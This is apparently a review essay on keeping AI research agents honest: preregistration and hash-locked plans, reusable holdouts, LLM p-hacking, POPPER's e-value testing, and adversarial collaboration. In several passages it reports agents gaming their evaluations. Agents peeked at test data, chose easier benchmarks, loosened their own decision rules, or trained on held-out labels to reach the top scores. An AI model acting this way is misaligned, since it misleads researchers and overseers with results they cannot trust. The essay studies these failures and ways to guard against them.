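The researchers in these psychology and economics studies mostly decided for themselves whether to preregister. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that those who preregister may be more conscientious, and such people would probably report fewer false positives anyway.

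Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists think the effects it studies do not exist, so nearly all its significant results are presumably false positives. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites research showing that the field's early forerunner of Registered Reports contained fewer significant results than its traditional journal articles. The researchers who wrote those reports may still have differed from other parapsychologists in other ways.

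### A success story that a journal retracted

In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported that replications of 16 new findings succeeded 86% of the time when laboratories used preregistration and other recommended practices. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* cites the result as a sign that such practices can drastically increase the replication rate.

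*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The authors had said that their analyses were preregistered, but those behind the main claim were not, and the authors already knew the data when they chose some of them. Even without this problem, the study could not have isolated the effect of preregistration, because the laboratories applied all the practices together.

A research agent could easily make the same mistake. If it preregisters each experiment but not the conclusion it will draw from all of them, it can still pick the summary that looks best.

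### How often do researchers keep to their plans?

*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Only two followed the plan completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures, nine disclosed none, and the rest disclosed some.

Departing from a plan can be the right decision. Van den Akker and colleagues had planned to count every preregistered hypothesis, but later realised that including predictions of no effect would make their comparison unfair. They left these out, disclosed the change, and reported the result both ways (p = 0.96 and p = 0.98), so readers can see that it made no difference.

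Readers can only judge departures from a registered plan that someone has found. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for making structured comparisons between a registration and the resulting paper. A research system could run such a comparison on every paper its agents write.

### What a plan cannot fix

A plan limits the choice of analysis, but it does not make the hypothesis informative or the test severe. Suppose a theory predicts only that two groups of people will differ. Almost any two groups differ a little, and a large enough sample will detect the difference, so a preregistered success is little evidence for the theory. The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who support preregistration, wrote in 2021 that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science.

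*The Certainty Bound* formalizes a related problem. When a confounder drives an association, a larger sample makes the test more likely to reject the null hypothesis even though the supposed cause has no effect. The rates of true and false positives both approach 100%, so a significant result no longer helps tell a true hypothesis from a false one. An agent could follow a perfect plan for the health survey and confirm that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, when the real reason is that they spend more time outdoors.

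Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, proposes a commitment that also covers the fit between the data and the method. Before anyone makes a causal claim with an AI's help, the "analysis contract" requires three things:

- a method-data contract, which deals with whether the data can support the chosen method
- an audit of the data
- a statement of which result would count against the claim

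In one of Ashton's examples, a state education agency evaluates a reading programme that 30 school districts adopted in 2023. The state switched to a different reading test that same year. An AI finds a significant jump in reading scores, but the jump reflects the new test. A preregistered analysis would have found the same jump, whereas an audit of the data could have revealed the switch.

An analyst who asks an AI whether the data meet the method's assumptions may get a confident yes, because models tend to give the answer a user seems to want. Ashton therefore considers advance commitment necessary but not sufficient, and also calls for adversarial review and mechanical checks. The contract is a proposal, which Ashton illustrates with composite cases.

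### Why agents need a stricter commitment

A human scientist usually has to run the whole study in secret before faking a preregistration. An agent that already has the data can do this in minutes. It can also discard its failed runs and present the successful one as its first.

An agent can follow every plan exactly and still mislead. If it registers 20 plans for independent tests of a false hypothesis, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will give a significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) notes that registries have some protection against this. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after an embargo.

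The model's training data may also have included the dataset or papers about it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) calls such contamination "almost inevitable" when a test uses existing datasets. An agent could then write its plan before opening the file and still predict roughly what it will find. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports more direct problems with two open-source research systems, which looked at test data during training and picked easier benchmarks.

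Putting a plan in an agent's prompt is not enough to make the agent follow it. In *From Plan to Action* (2026), coding agents that shared a scaffold and a standard plan for fixing software bugs varied widely in how closely they followed the plan. Agents without any plan took many of the same steps, so an agent that seems to obey its plan may just be doing what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues saw research agents depart from the direction they had been given, and in some of the Claude Code runs on immigration, the agent loosened its own decision rules.

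The Agentic Scientist, the system by Lange and colleagues, enforces part of a commitment by rejecting plans with missing fields before any experiment runs. But a program that fails the checks written for it can still become the current best because of its score, since the system makes those two decisions separately.

### What makes a commitment binding

Researchers who evaluate agents already have much of what they need to commit to a plan in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for experiments that use agents as subjects, and asks conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard for them. The same tools could be used to commit an agent that does research to its own plan.

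An agent's plan needs a timestamp and a copy that the agent cannot alter. The usual tool is a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone edits the file. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark of agents that manage a year of experiments they cannot undo, used hashes to lock 167 files, including its code and settings. The run could not start unless every hash matched. The team also committed to its random seeds by publishing salted hashes, which are computed after adding random text to each seed so that nobody can find it by trying likely numbers. The lock did not cover the preregistration documents, whose hashes the team recorded only afterwards.

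The scaffold also has to log every run. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists what a laboratory system should keep for each attempt, including raw signals, failures, inconclusive outcomes and retries. For each claim, the system should also keep the candidates the claim was selected from. A reader could then see whether a reported success was the only attempt or the best of 50.

The agent should not have access to the data until its plan is fixed. A server could hold the data and release them only after receiving a hash of the plan. This does not help if the model was trained on the data, so the safest data are new measurements or a private dataset.

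Finally, the plan needs a rule for handling failures. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the team could rerun a failed part only after logging the reason in an append-only file. After one part had failed four times, the team wrote down, before trying again, that a fifth failure would count as missing data. The fifth attempt failed, and they reported the result as missing. Without that rule, they could have kept trying until they got a result they liked.

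### How repeated use wears out a holdout

A holdout set gives an unbiased score the first time an agent uses it. After that, the agent learns something about the holdout from each score and can use that to decide what to try next.

Suppose a holdout contains 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an agent submits 100 predictors that guess at random. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 54% by luck. If the agent then reverses the answers of every predictor that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100 on each case, the vote will score about 60% on the holdout, but its accuracy on new data will still be 50%.

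Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). The analyst never sees the holdout and can only request scores from a program, which computes each score on both the training data and the holdout. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering after finding a set number of large differences.

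In the example, suppose the training set also has 1,000 cases and the threshold is five percentage points. A random predictor's two scores will nearly always be within five points, so the agent receives mostly training scores and builds its vote from those. The vote scores about 60% on the training data but about 50% on the holdout. That difference exceeds the threshold, so the program returns roughly 50%, and the agent learns that its vote is worthless.

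This kind of holdout can answer many more questions than an ordinary one because only large differences use up the allowance. It protects scores that average over many cases. An agent that runs a series of significance tests also needs to control its error rate across them.

### When the holdout comes from the same year

Even an unused holdout may share peculiarities with the data that an agent used for tuning. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agents trained it on flights from 2005 and checked their progress on flights from 2006. The final test used a million other flights from 2006, which the agents never saw, and measured AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

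Across 446 runs that followed the data rules, the agents' programs raised AUC by an average of 0.0280 on flights from 2006. On a million flights from 2007, the average gain was 0.0092, two thirds smaller. On these later flights, 33 programs scored below the starting program, though none had on the 2006 flights. The starting program scored slightly higher on the 2007 flights, so the smaller gain wasn't just a result of those flights being harder to predict.

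Repeated use of the holdout cannot explain this, because the agents never received a score from it. They had probably tuned their programs to something particular about 2006, though Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not test what. Lange and colleagues' system checks that its search and final evaluation use separate data, but that check would miss this problem if both sets came from the same year.

The study also shows why a research system should check compliance before it compares scores. Ten of the 312 runs in the main set broke the data rules, for example by training on the labelled 2006 flights that were meant only for checking progress. These ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka suggest putting the labels behind a scoring program, so that agents can get a score without being able to train on them.

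### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues take the idea of unseen data further, for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument. A researcher might, for instance, ask a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a diet programme. By rewording the prompt or changing the settings, the researcher can keep trying until the model gives the desired answer. An ordinary preregistration does not prevent this, because the model is always available for secret trial runs. The proposed protocol has four steps:

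1. Finalise the procedure on current models.
2. Preregister the prompts, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases the first eligible model.
4. Run the preregistered procedure on that model.

The team tested the protocol on two tasks where it knew there was no effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-written. The team assumed humans wrote them all, since the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of consecutive days from food diaries. The second day actually had fewer calories about half the time.

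Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

Hacks that worked on one model failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. The team also preregistered its own test on March 25, 2026. Seven hacks had worked on the last model before that date, and six failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

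The definition of a hack was lenient. By the paper's calculation, a diary result has to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two results in its table do. Most of the diary "hacks" were therefore shifts too small to give a researcher a significant finding.

Of all the valid diary results, 24% reached 53%. Configurations that had worked as hacks on one model reached it on the next model 27% of the time, so choosing a known hack gave almost no advantage. In the review task, 12% of all results reached the threshold, but 26% of the hacks reached it again on the next model. Some of those hacks probably did carry over, though this is based on only six cases.

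Committing in advance provides the protection, because results on a new model can be hacked too. On Grok 4.20, 5 of the 22 results crossed the thresholds, so a researcher who had waited for that model without committing to a configuration could have searched for one that worked.

The protocol causes little delay or loss of sensitivity. In the period studied, the median wait for an eligible model was about ten days. When the team added real effects of known size to the diary data, the next model detected them about as reliably as a second measurement with the same model. A researcher could try to get around the protocol by preregistering the configuration most likely to carry over, but the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks in that case. Both tasks had only two possible answers and 100 items, so other kinds of measurement could give different results.

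Thomas and colleagues recommend building the protocol into autonomous research systems. The protocol would apply when an agent uses a language model to produce its data, for instance by classifying interviews. It would not help an agent that analyses a health survey or trains an image classifier, because a new language model leaves the survey and the images unchanged. The closest equivalent for that agent is to commit to a plan for data that nobody has collected yet, such as records of next year's flights.

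### Has anyone tested preregistration on agents?

No published study seems to have compared the same research agents with and without a binding plan. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes ReplicatorBench, which requires agents to preregister a plan before they try to replicate a published study. Since every agent must preregister, the benchmark cannot show whether preregistering makes their results more reliable.

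*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) presents Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain scans that can seal a hashed "commitment card" before a run. But the example with a sealed card used a fixed program without a language model. The three analyses with outside collaborators had no card and relied on hypotheses from the collaborators' protocols. In Thomas and colleagues' study, the researchers wrote the configurations themselves, so the study did not test whether an agent would find a way around the commitment.

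A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could reuse Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated datasets, which contain no real effects but in which GPT-6-Luna nearly always reported a significant effect. They could have the agent analyze these datasets with no plan, with a plan in its prompt, or with a plan that the scaffold enforces before it releases the data. If enforcement works, the false positive rate should fall to about 5%. Adding datasets with real effects would show how many of them the agent misses because it must follow its plan.

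## How can repeated refutation attempts keep the error rate under control?

An agent can control its error rate by turning each test result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that it can multiply from one test to the next. It can then check the running product after every test and stop at any point. The POPPER system works this way, and in trials on shuffled data it wrongly confirmed 8% to 10% of false hypotheses, about the 10% it allows. But this method guarantees error control only if every test is valid and follows from the hypothesis, and language models often get this wrong.

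### Why stopping at a good result breaks p-values

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the researcher decided beforehand how many tests to run. An agent that tries to refute a hypothesis usually runs one test, looks at the result and then decides whether to run another.

Combining p-values does not control the error rate if the agent can stop as soon as the combined result is significant. Fisher's method multiplies several independent p-values and calculates how often chance would make the product that small. Suppose an agent uses it to test a false hypothesis with α = 0.1. If the agent plans three tests and combines their p-values only at the end, it has a 10% chance of a false positive. If it recalculates the combined p-value after each test and stops once the value is 0.1 or less, the chance is 14.7% with up to two tests and 17.8% with up to three, and it keeps rising with more tests.

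### What an e-value is

An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

This works like a bet. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and a gambler stakes half their money on heads at each toss, at even odds. Each toss multiplies the money by 1.5 or 0.5. These multipliers are e-values because they average 1 if the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the gambler's money will typically grow tenfold in about a dozen tosses.

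If the coin is fair, no rule about when to stop can raise the gambler's expected money above the starting amount. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops on reaching 10. If the chance of ever getting there were more than 10%, the expected money would be more than 1, which is impossible. In general, if Eₙ is the product of the first n e-values and the null hypothesis is true,

Pr(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

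The result holds for any number of tests, even if the agent chooses each test based on earlier results, as long as each new e-value still averages at most 1 given everything the agent has already seen.

Most statistical software produces p-values, so an agent needs a way to convert them. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) proves that any decreasing function will do if its average over p-values from 0 to 1 is at most 1. POPPER uses

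e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

which averages exactly 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 1/(2√p). A p-value of 1 then halves the total, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 0.01 multiplies it by 5.

Converting p-values to e-values makes each test much weaker. At α = 0.1, the total has to reach 10, and a single test can do that only with a p-value of 0.0025 or less. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that essentially the only way to convert an e-value back into a p-value is to divide 1 by it. Converting a p-value of 0.01 to an e-value and back therefore gives 0.2.

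### How POPPER works

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe POPPER, which takes a hypothesis in plain language and tests it in rounds:

1. A design agent reads the hypothesis, a description of the available data, and the earlier tests with their p-values. It sees column names and sample rows, but not the full data. It proposes a narrower claim to test, called a sub-hypothesis, and states its null hypothesis.
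2. The design agent criticises its own proposal. It asks whether the sub-hypothesis would be false if the main hypothesis were false, whether the test repeats an earlier one, and whether the data can answer it.
3. A relevance checker, which is another call to a language model, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1. In the published traces it accepted scores of 0.8 and rejected scores of 0.6.
4. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis in Python and reports a p-value.
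5. A program converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the total.
6. If the total reaches 1/α, POPPER rejects the main null hypothesis and declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a set limit.

Huang and colleagues prove that POPPER validates a false hypothesis with probability at most α under three assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is true as well.
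- Each e-value averages at most 1 under its own null hypothesis, given the data used in earlier rounds, and the model's training did not depend on the data.
- The decision to stop depends only on what the system has already observed.

POPPER meets the third assumption by design, because it uses the running total to decide when to stop. The other two depend on the language model. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) gives the matching condition for p-values. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less must be at most 5% regardless of the results of earlier rounds, and the same must hold for every other threshold.

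### The ZAP70 example

In one run, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), an immune signalling protein. The p-values below are as published, and the e-values are calculated using the formula with κ = 0.5.

| What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between ZAP70 and proteins of the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
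| Correlated activity of ZAP70 and IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Genetic variants that affect both ZAP70 and IL-2 pathway activity | None | 0.5 (inferred) | 1.33 |
| Links between rare ZAP70 variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

The total passes 10 in the last round, so POPPER validates the hypothesis. The published total of 30.78 matches the table, apart from rounding, only if the third test, which produced no p-value, counts as 0.5. Leaving that test out would give 61.5.

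That does not match the paper's description, in which POPPER records a failed test and moves on. Its published algorithm also leaves failed tests out of the product. A trace from another run may explain the difference. In that run, the execution agent printed a shortened list of gene names, wrongly concluded that the genes it needed were missing, and reported a default p-value of 1, which halved the product. POPPER probably handled the third ZAP70 test the same way.

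The choice does not change the verdict on ZAP70, but it can affect the error rate. The formula never gives less than 0.5, so counting a failed test as 0.5 is always cautious. Leaving tests out is safe only if they fail for reasons unrelated to their results. If an agent dropped every test with a p-value above 0.25, each round would multiply the total by 1.25 on average under the null hypothesis, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. They consider leaving out a test harmless when it could not have run at all, and report few harmful cases.

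### Measured error rates and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench contains 86 true hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology and economics. TargetVal contains hypotheses about whether a gene regulates one of two immune signals, IL-2 or interferon-gamma. Its answers come from laboratory screens that alter gene activity, and POPPER receives 22 tables of biological data. The team created false hypotheses by randomly shuffling columns in the data.

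The table gives results at α = 0.1 with Claude Sonnet 3.5. POPPER could run up to three tests on DiscoveryBench and five on TargetVal.

| Version | Type I error, DiscoveryBench | Type I error, IL-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, IL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
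| Model estimates the strength of evidence itself | 15.2% | 1.6% | 42.8% | 18.5% |
| Execution agent writes code directly, without step-by-step reasoning | 14.0% | 10.5% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| Ordinary agent without POPPER | 7.8% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 1.0% |

On interferon-gamma, POPPER had an error rate of 8.5% and power of 59.1%. The ordinary agent rarely validated a false hypothesis about genes, but it almost never validated a true one either.

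Removing the relevance checker quadrupled the error rate on IL-2. Using Fisher's method more than tripled it, and having the model estimate the evidence gave erratic results. In *POPPER*, a talk about the system, Jin (2025) explains that language models were good at computing valid p-values but not at producing e-values directly.

The choice of model mattered as much as the statistics. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, POPPER validated 78% of the false IL-2 hypotheses. With OpenAI's o1, it validated 3.1%, but its power fell to 33.6%. These models are now several generations old, and no published study seems to have repeated the error tests with newer ones.

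### Comparison with nine human experts

The team also recruited nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians and gave each of them two IL-2 hypotheses to test with the same data. Nine of the 18 hypotheses were true. According to the figures in Jin's talk, POPPER and the experts both confirmed six of the nine true hypotheses, a power of 66.7%. POPPER's error rate was 11.1% and the experts' was 22.2%, a difference of one hypothesis. POPPER finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

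Huang and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy, but a study with only nine participants could have missed a large difference. Two of the participants described themselves as beginners in statistical hypothesis testing, and two as beginners in analysing genetic data. The comparison shows that POPPER was much faster, but only weakly supports the claim that it was as accurate.

### Why an error rate of 10% is a warning sign

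An error rate close to α might suggest that POPPER's assumptions hold. In fact, it suggests the opposite. With κ = 0.5, the formula is so cautious that valid, independent tests would produce far fewer errors:

| Maximum number of tests | Expected error rate if all tests were valid and independent | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (DiscoveryBench) | 1.0% | 10.3% |
| 5 (TargetVal) | 1.8% | 8.2% and 8.5% |

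The measured rates are about five to ten times the expected ones. Overlap between tests could explain some of the gap, but even if the agent ran the same valid test three times and counted it as three separate results, the error rate would be only 5.4%. Some of the p-values were therefore probably invalid, but the formula is conservative enough that the total error stayed near 10%.

Huang and colleagues' analysis of 128 failed runs, which includes missed true hypotheses as well as false positives, supports the same conclusion. The agent misinterpreted a p-value or overlooked important context in 35.9% of these runs, chose a test that did not follow from the main hypothesis in 17.2%, and implemented a test incorrectly in 8.6%. The researchers saw no signs of p-hacking.

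Two of the assumptions are also easier to meet with shuffled data than in real research. Shuffling a column breaks its link with the other columns, including any link that a confounder caused, and creates data that the model cannot have seen in training. The measured error rates therefore provide little evidence about error rates when confounders are present or the model has already seen the data.

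### Do the tests follow from the hypothesis?

Confounding violates the first assumption. In another run, POPPER tested whether the gene GRAP2 regulates IL-2, and began by checking whether the two genes are active in the same tissues. But both could be more active in tissues with many immune cells, even if neither affects the other. The main null hypothesis would then be true even though the test's null hypothesis is false. POPPER would be right to reject the test's null hypothesis, but this would not justify any conclusion about the main one.

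The relevance checker gave this test 0.8, while noting that correlation is "not definitive proof of causation". Its instructions help to explain the score, because they tell it to judge how strong and specific the evidence would be, not whether the main null hypothesis implies the test's null hypothesis. The design agent's self-critique does check for that implication, but in this run the agent concluded that an unrelated gene would show no "biology-driven" correlation and approved the test.

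Three of the paper's authors rated 90 proposed tests with the checker's rubric. They considered 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker. Because both used the same rubric, the comparison cannot show how many of the tests followed from the hypotheses being tested.

An execution agent can also implement a sound design incorrectly. In one false positive, the design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent looked only at variants that affect RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that may not produce IL-2. The result was highly significant but irrelevant to whether RAB39A regulates IL-2.

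Other systems check even less. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that systems that check whether a hypothesis is testable mostly look at its form, such as whether it is specific. It adds that agents now routinely compute p-values but have no comparable way to check whether a test is appropriate and has enough power.

### Reused and remembered data

Jin explains that POPPER meets the second assumption if it does not reuse data. But all four tests in the GRAP2 run used the same table of gene activity. Their p-values were 0.031, 0.183, 0.028 and 0.056, and their e-values multiplied to 20.9, so POPPER validated the hypothesis.

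Three of these tests measured how closely the two genes' activity levels matched across the same tissues, and the fourth recorded only whether each gene was active. If the match was a coincidence, it probably strengthened the apparent evidence in every round, so multiplying the results counted the same coincidence several times.

When tests share data, averaging their e-values is safer than multiplying them. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that a weighted average of e-values is also an e-value, whereas multiplication requires independence or a suitable sequence. The average of the four GRAP2 e-values is 2.3, far below 10. That average would be valid only if the agent had not used earlier results from the table to choose later tests. A scaffold could enforce the rule by recording which data each test used, then averaging e-values within a dataset and multiplying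 only across independent datasets.

The model may also have memorized the data during training. Huang and colleagues warn that in the extreme case this could lead to "severe p-hacking", because the agent could pick the tests that give significant results. They recommend datasets unlikely to appear in training data, but their own biological tables came from well-known public sources.

The POPPER paper cautions that an arbitrary language model does not automatically satisfy the assumptions behind its error control, and advises scientists who use POPPER to check them. It expects new laboratory experiments to make this easier, since an agent cannot have seen data that do not exist yet. But new data would remove confounding only if the experiment changed the supposed cause, for instance by switching off the gene GRAP2.

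### Is this falsification in Popper's sense?

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis rather than the scientist's hypothesis. It declares the scientist's hypothesis validated if it succeeds, but a failed attempt refutes neither hypothesis. This is close to ordinary significance testing. In Popper's account, by contrast, a failed prediction counts against the scientist's own theory.

Huang and colleagues blur this difference in their public summary, where they describe POPPER as challenging a hypothesis, which becomes more trustworthy if it survives. But POPPER gives a hypothesis no credit merely because no test contradicts it. Jin is more careful, and explains that the system tests implications of the null hypothesis. She adds that the team adopts Popper's view of how scientific testing works, but not necessarily his view of what counts as science.

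Mayo's idea of a severe test offers a better defence. When POPPER's assumptions hold, a false hypothesis has at least a 90% chance of failing validation at α = 0.1, so validation is good evidence. But a hypothesis that one gene regulates another can be false because the two genes are unrelated or because they are correlated for some other reason. POPPER's correlation tests are severe only against the first possibility.

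A failure to validate is much weaker evidence than a validation, but POPPER's instructions require the agent that writes the final summary to conclude "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis. The accurate conclusion would be "Not validated". With power of about 60%, POPPER would label about 40% of true hypotheses "False". If half of the hypotheses it tested were true and its error rate were 10%, about 31% of its "False" verdicts would be wrong.

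E-values could also support a more Popperian test. Suppose the scientist's hypothesis predicts that switching off a gene lowers IL-2 by at least 20%. An agent could treat "the fall is at least 20%" as the null hypothesis and collect e-values against it. If the combined e-value reached 1/α, the agent could reject the scientist's hypothesis, with at most an α chance of rejecting it wrongly. This test requires a numerical prediction, which "GRAP2 regulates IL-2" does not include.

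### From one hypothesis to many

POPPER limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately. If only 10% of the hypotheses it tests are true, an error rate of 10% and power of 60% mean that 60% of the hypotheses it validates will be false. Huang and colleagues give a similar warning and leave a solution to future work.

The simplest solution is to divide α by the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses and α = 0.1, each hypothesis's e-value would have to reach 1,000. A less strict goal is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hypotheses among those accepted. The e-BH procedure does this by ranking the hypotheses by their e-values. For 100 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, it accepts the top k if the k-th largest e-value is at least 1,000/k. So if 20 hypotheses have e-values of 50 or more, it accepts all 20.

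POPPER would have to change its stopping rule to use this procedure well. It now stops testing a hypothesis as soon as its total reaches 10, and if every total were exactly 10, e-BH would have to accept either all 100 hypotheses or none. The agent should therefore continue testing promising hypotheses past 10, which e-values allow without penalty.

Later work uses some of these ideas. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to limit false discoveries when an AI evaluator searches for behaviours in another model. It describes POPPER as similar in spirit, but designed to test a single hypothesis. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to verifiers, which judge whether an agent is doing its task correctly.

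Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as proof that agents can focus on refutation, but object that it has only reanalysed existing databases. Huang and colleagues had already written in 2025 that POPPER works with any source of valid p-values, including laboratory experiments, and that cost and time had limited them to existing data. Fa and Culjak want agents to design experiments that would distinguish between competing explanations. For the gene GRAP2, that would mean switching it off in immune cells and measuring how much IL-2 they still produce.

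## Does setting rival agents against each other expose false findings?

Scientists who disagree and then design a study together often find errors on both sides, though they rarely change their minds. Research agents could copy most of this procedure, but no published study seems to have tested the full procedure with agents. The closest evidence comes from AI reviewers. Two reviewers built on different models can catch errors that two copies of one model miss, but AI reviewers repeat one another far more than human reviewers do.

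### The Linda dispute

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on a test and state in advance which outcomes would count against each side. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman tried this on a long-running dispute about how people judge probabilities, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They presented the method as new, but a later *Erratum* (2001) credits Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with a similar collaboration in 1988.

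The argument concerned a fictional woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman attributed this error to people judging by how closely Linda resembles a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused it, since "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does. He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that the error would disappear when people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

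Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Separate groups of students estimated each number, so nobody compared the descriptions directly. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

| Experiment | Unrelated categories judged alongside | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
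| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction for "and are" held in experiments 1 and 3, and Hertwig's held in experiment 2. Nobody had expected the unrelated categories to matter. Hertwig then accepted that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override the stereotype. They still disagreed about the mechanism.

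Some results from the jointly designed study did not replicate. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a replication database, lists a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues. They found the conjunction error again for Linda but no support for the explanation based on wording, and they found no error for a second character, James.

Mellers and colleagues also published a protocol for others to use. Its main rules are:

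- Each side names results that would change its mind and explains in advance how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter records this.
- Both sides accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment.
- The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
- Everyone signs a joint article, with separate discussions where they still disagree.

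### Why opponents seldom concede

The protocol requires written predictions because people reinterpret a test once they know its result. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes experiments he ran with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, to settle a disagreement about attention. He would design a test, and she would agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he predicted, she would think of a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his view. He called this sudden ingenuity the "15 IQ point benefit".

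His explanation is that people normally reason forward from a theory and cannot see how it would produce their opponent's result. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to a small change in the theory that allows it. He concluded that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters".

Kahneman still thought the method worthwhile. Researchers bias their studies by choosing experiments they expect to favour their own theory, often without noticing. An opponent pushes for experiments that the theory might fail. All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations gave messy results, and both sides had made wrong predictions. He came to see that as a good outcome because it exposed weaknesses that neither side would have looked for alone.

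### A conflict about income and happiness

In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers looked for an explanation that would fit both findings, with Mellers again as the neutral party.

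They suspected that happiness levels off only for an unhappy minority. They tested this on Killingsworth's data, in which 33,391 employed American adults had reported on their phones how they felt at random moments. After allowing for inflation and differences in the income bands, they expected the levelling at about $100,000. Among the least happy 15% of people, happiness rose quickly up to that income and hardly at all beyond it. In the middle of the distribution, it kept rising at much the same rate. Among the happiest, it rose faster above $100,000, which the team had not predicted.

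The comparison revealed a mistake in each original study. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and people with high incomes answered yes to the questions about good feelings 89% of the time. The questions could not separate fairly happy people from very happy ones, so they measured unhappiness rather than happiness. Killingsworth had analysed averages, which hid opposite trends at the two ends of the scale.

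These patterns are small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. The team also refined its account over many versions using the same data, so a test on new data would be useful. Deaton did not take part, and the team warns readers not to assume that he agrees.

### Two theories of consciousness

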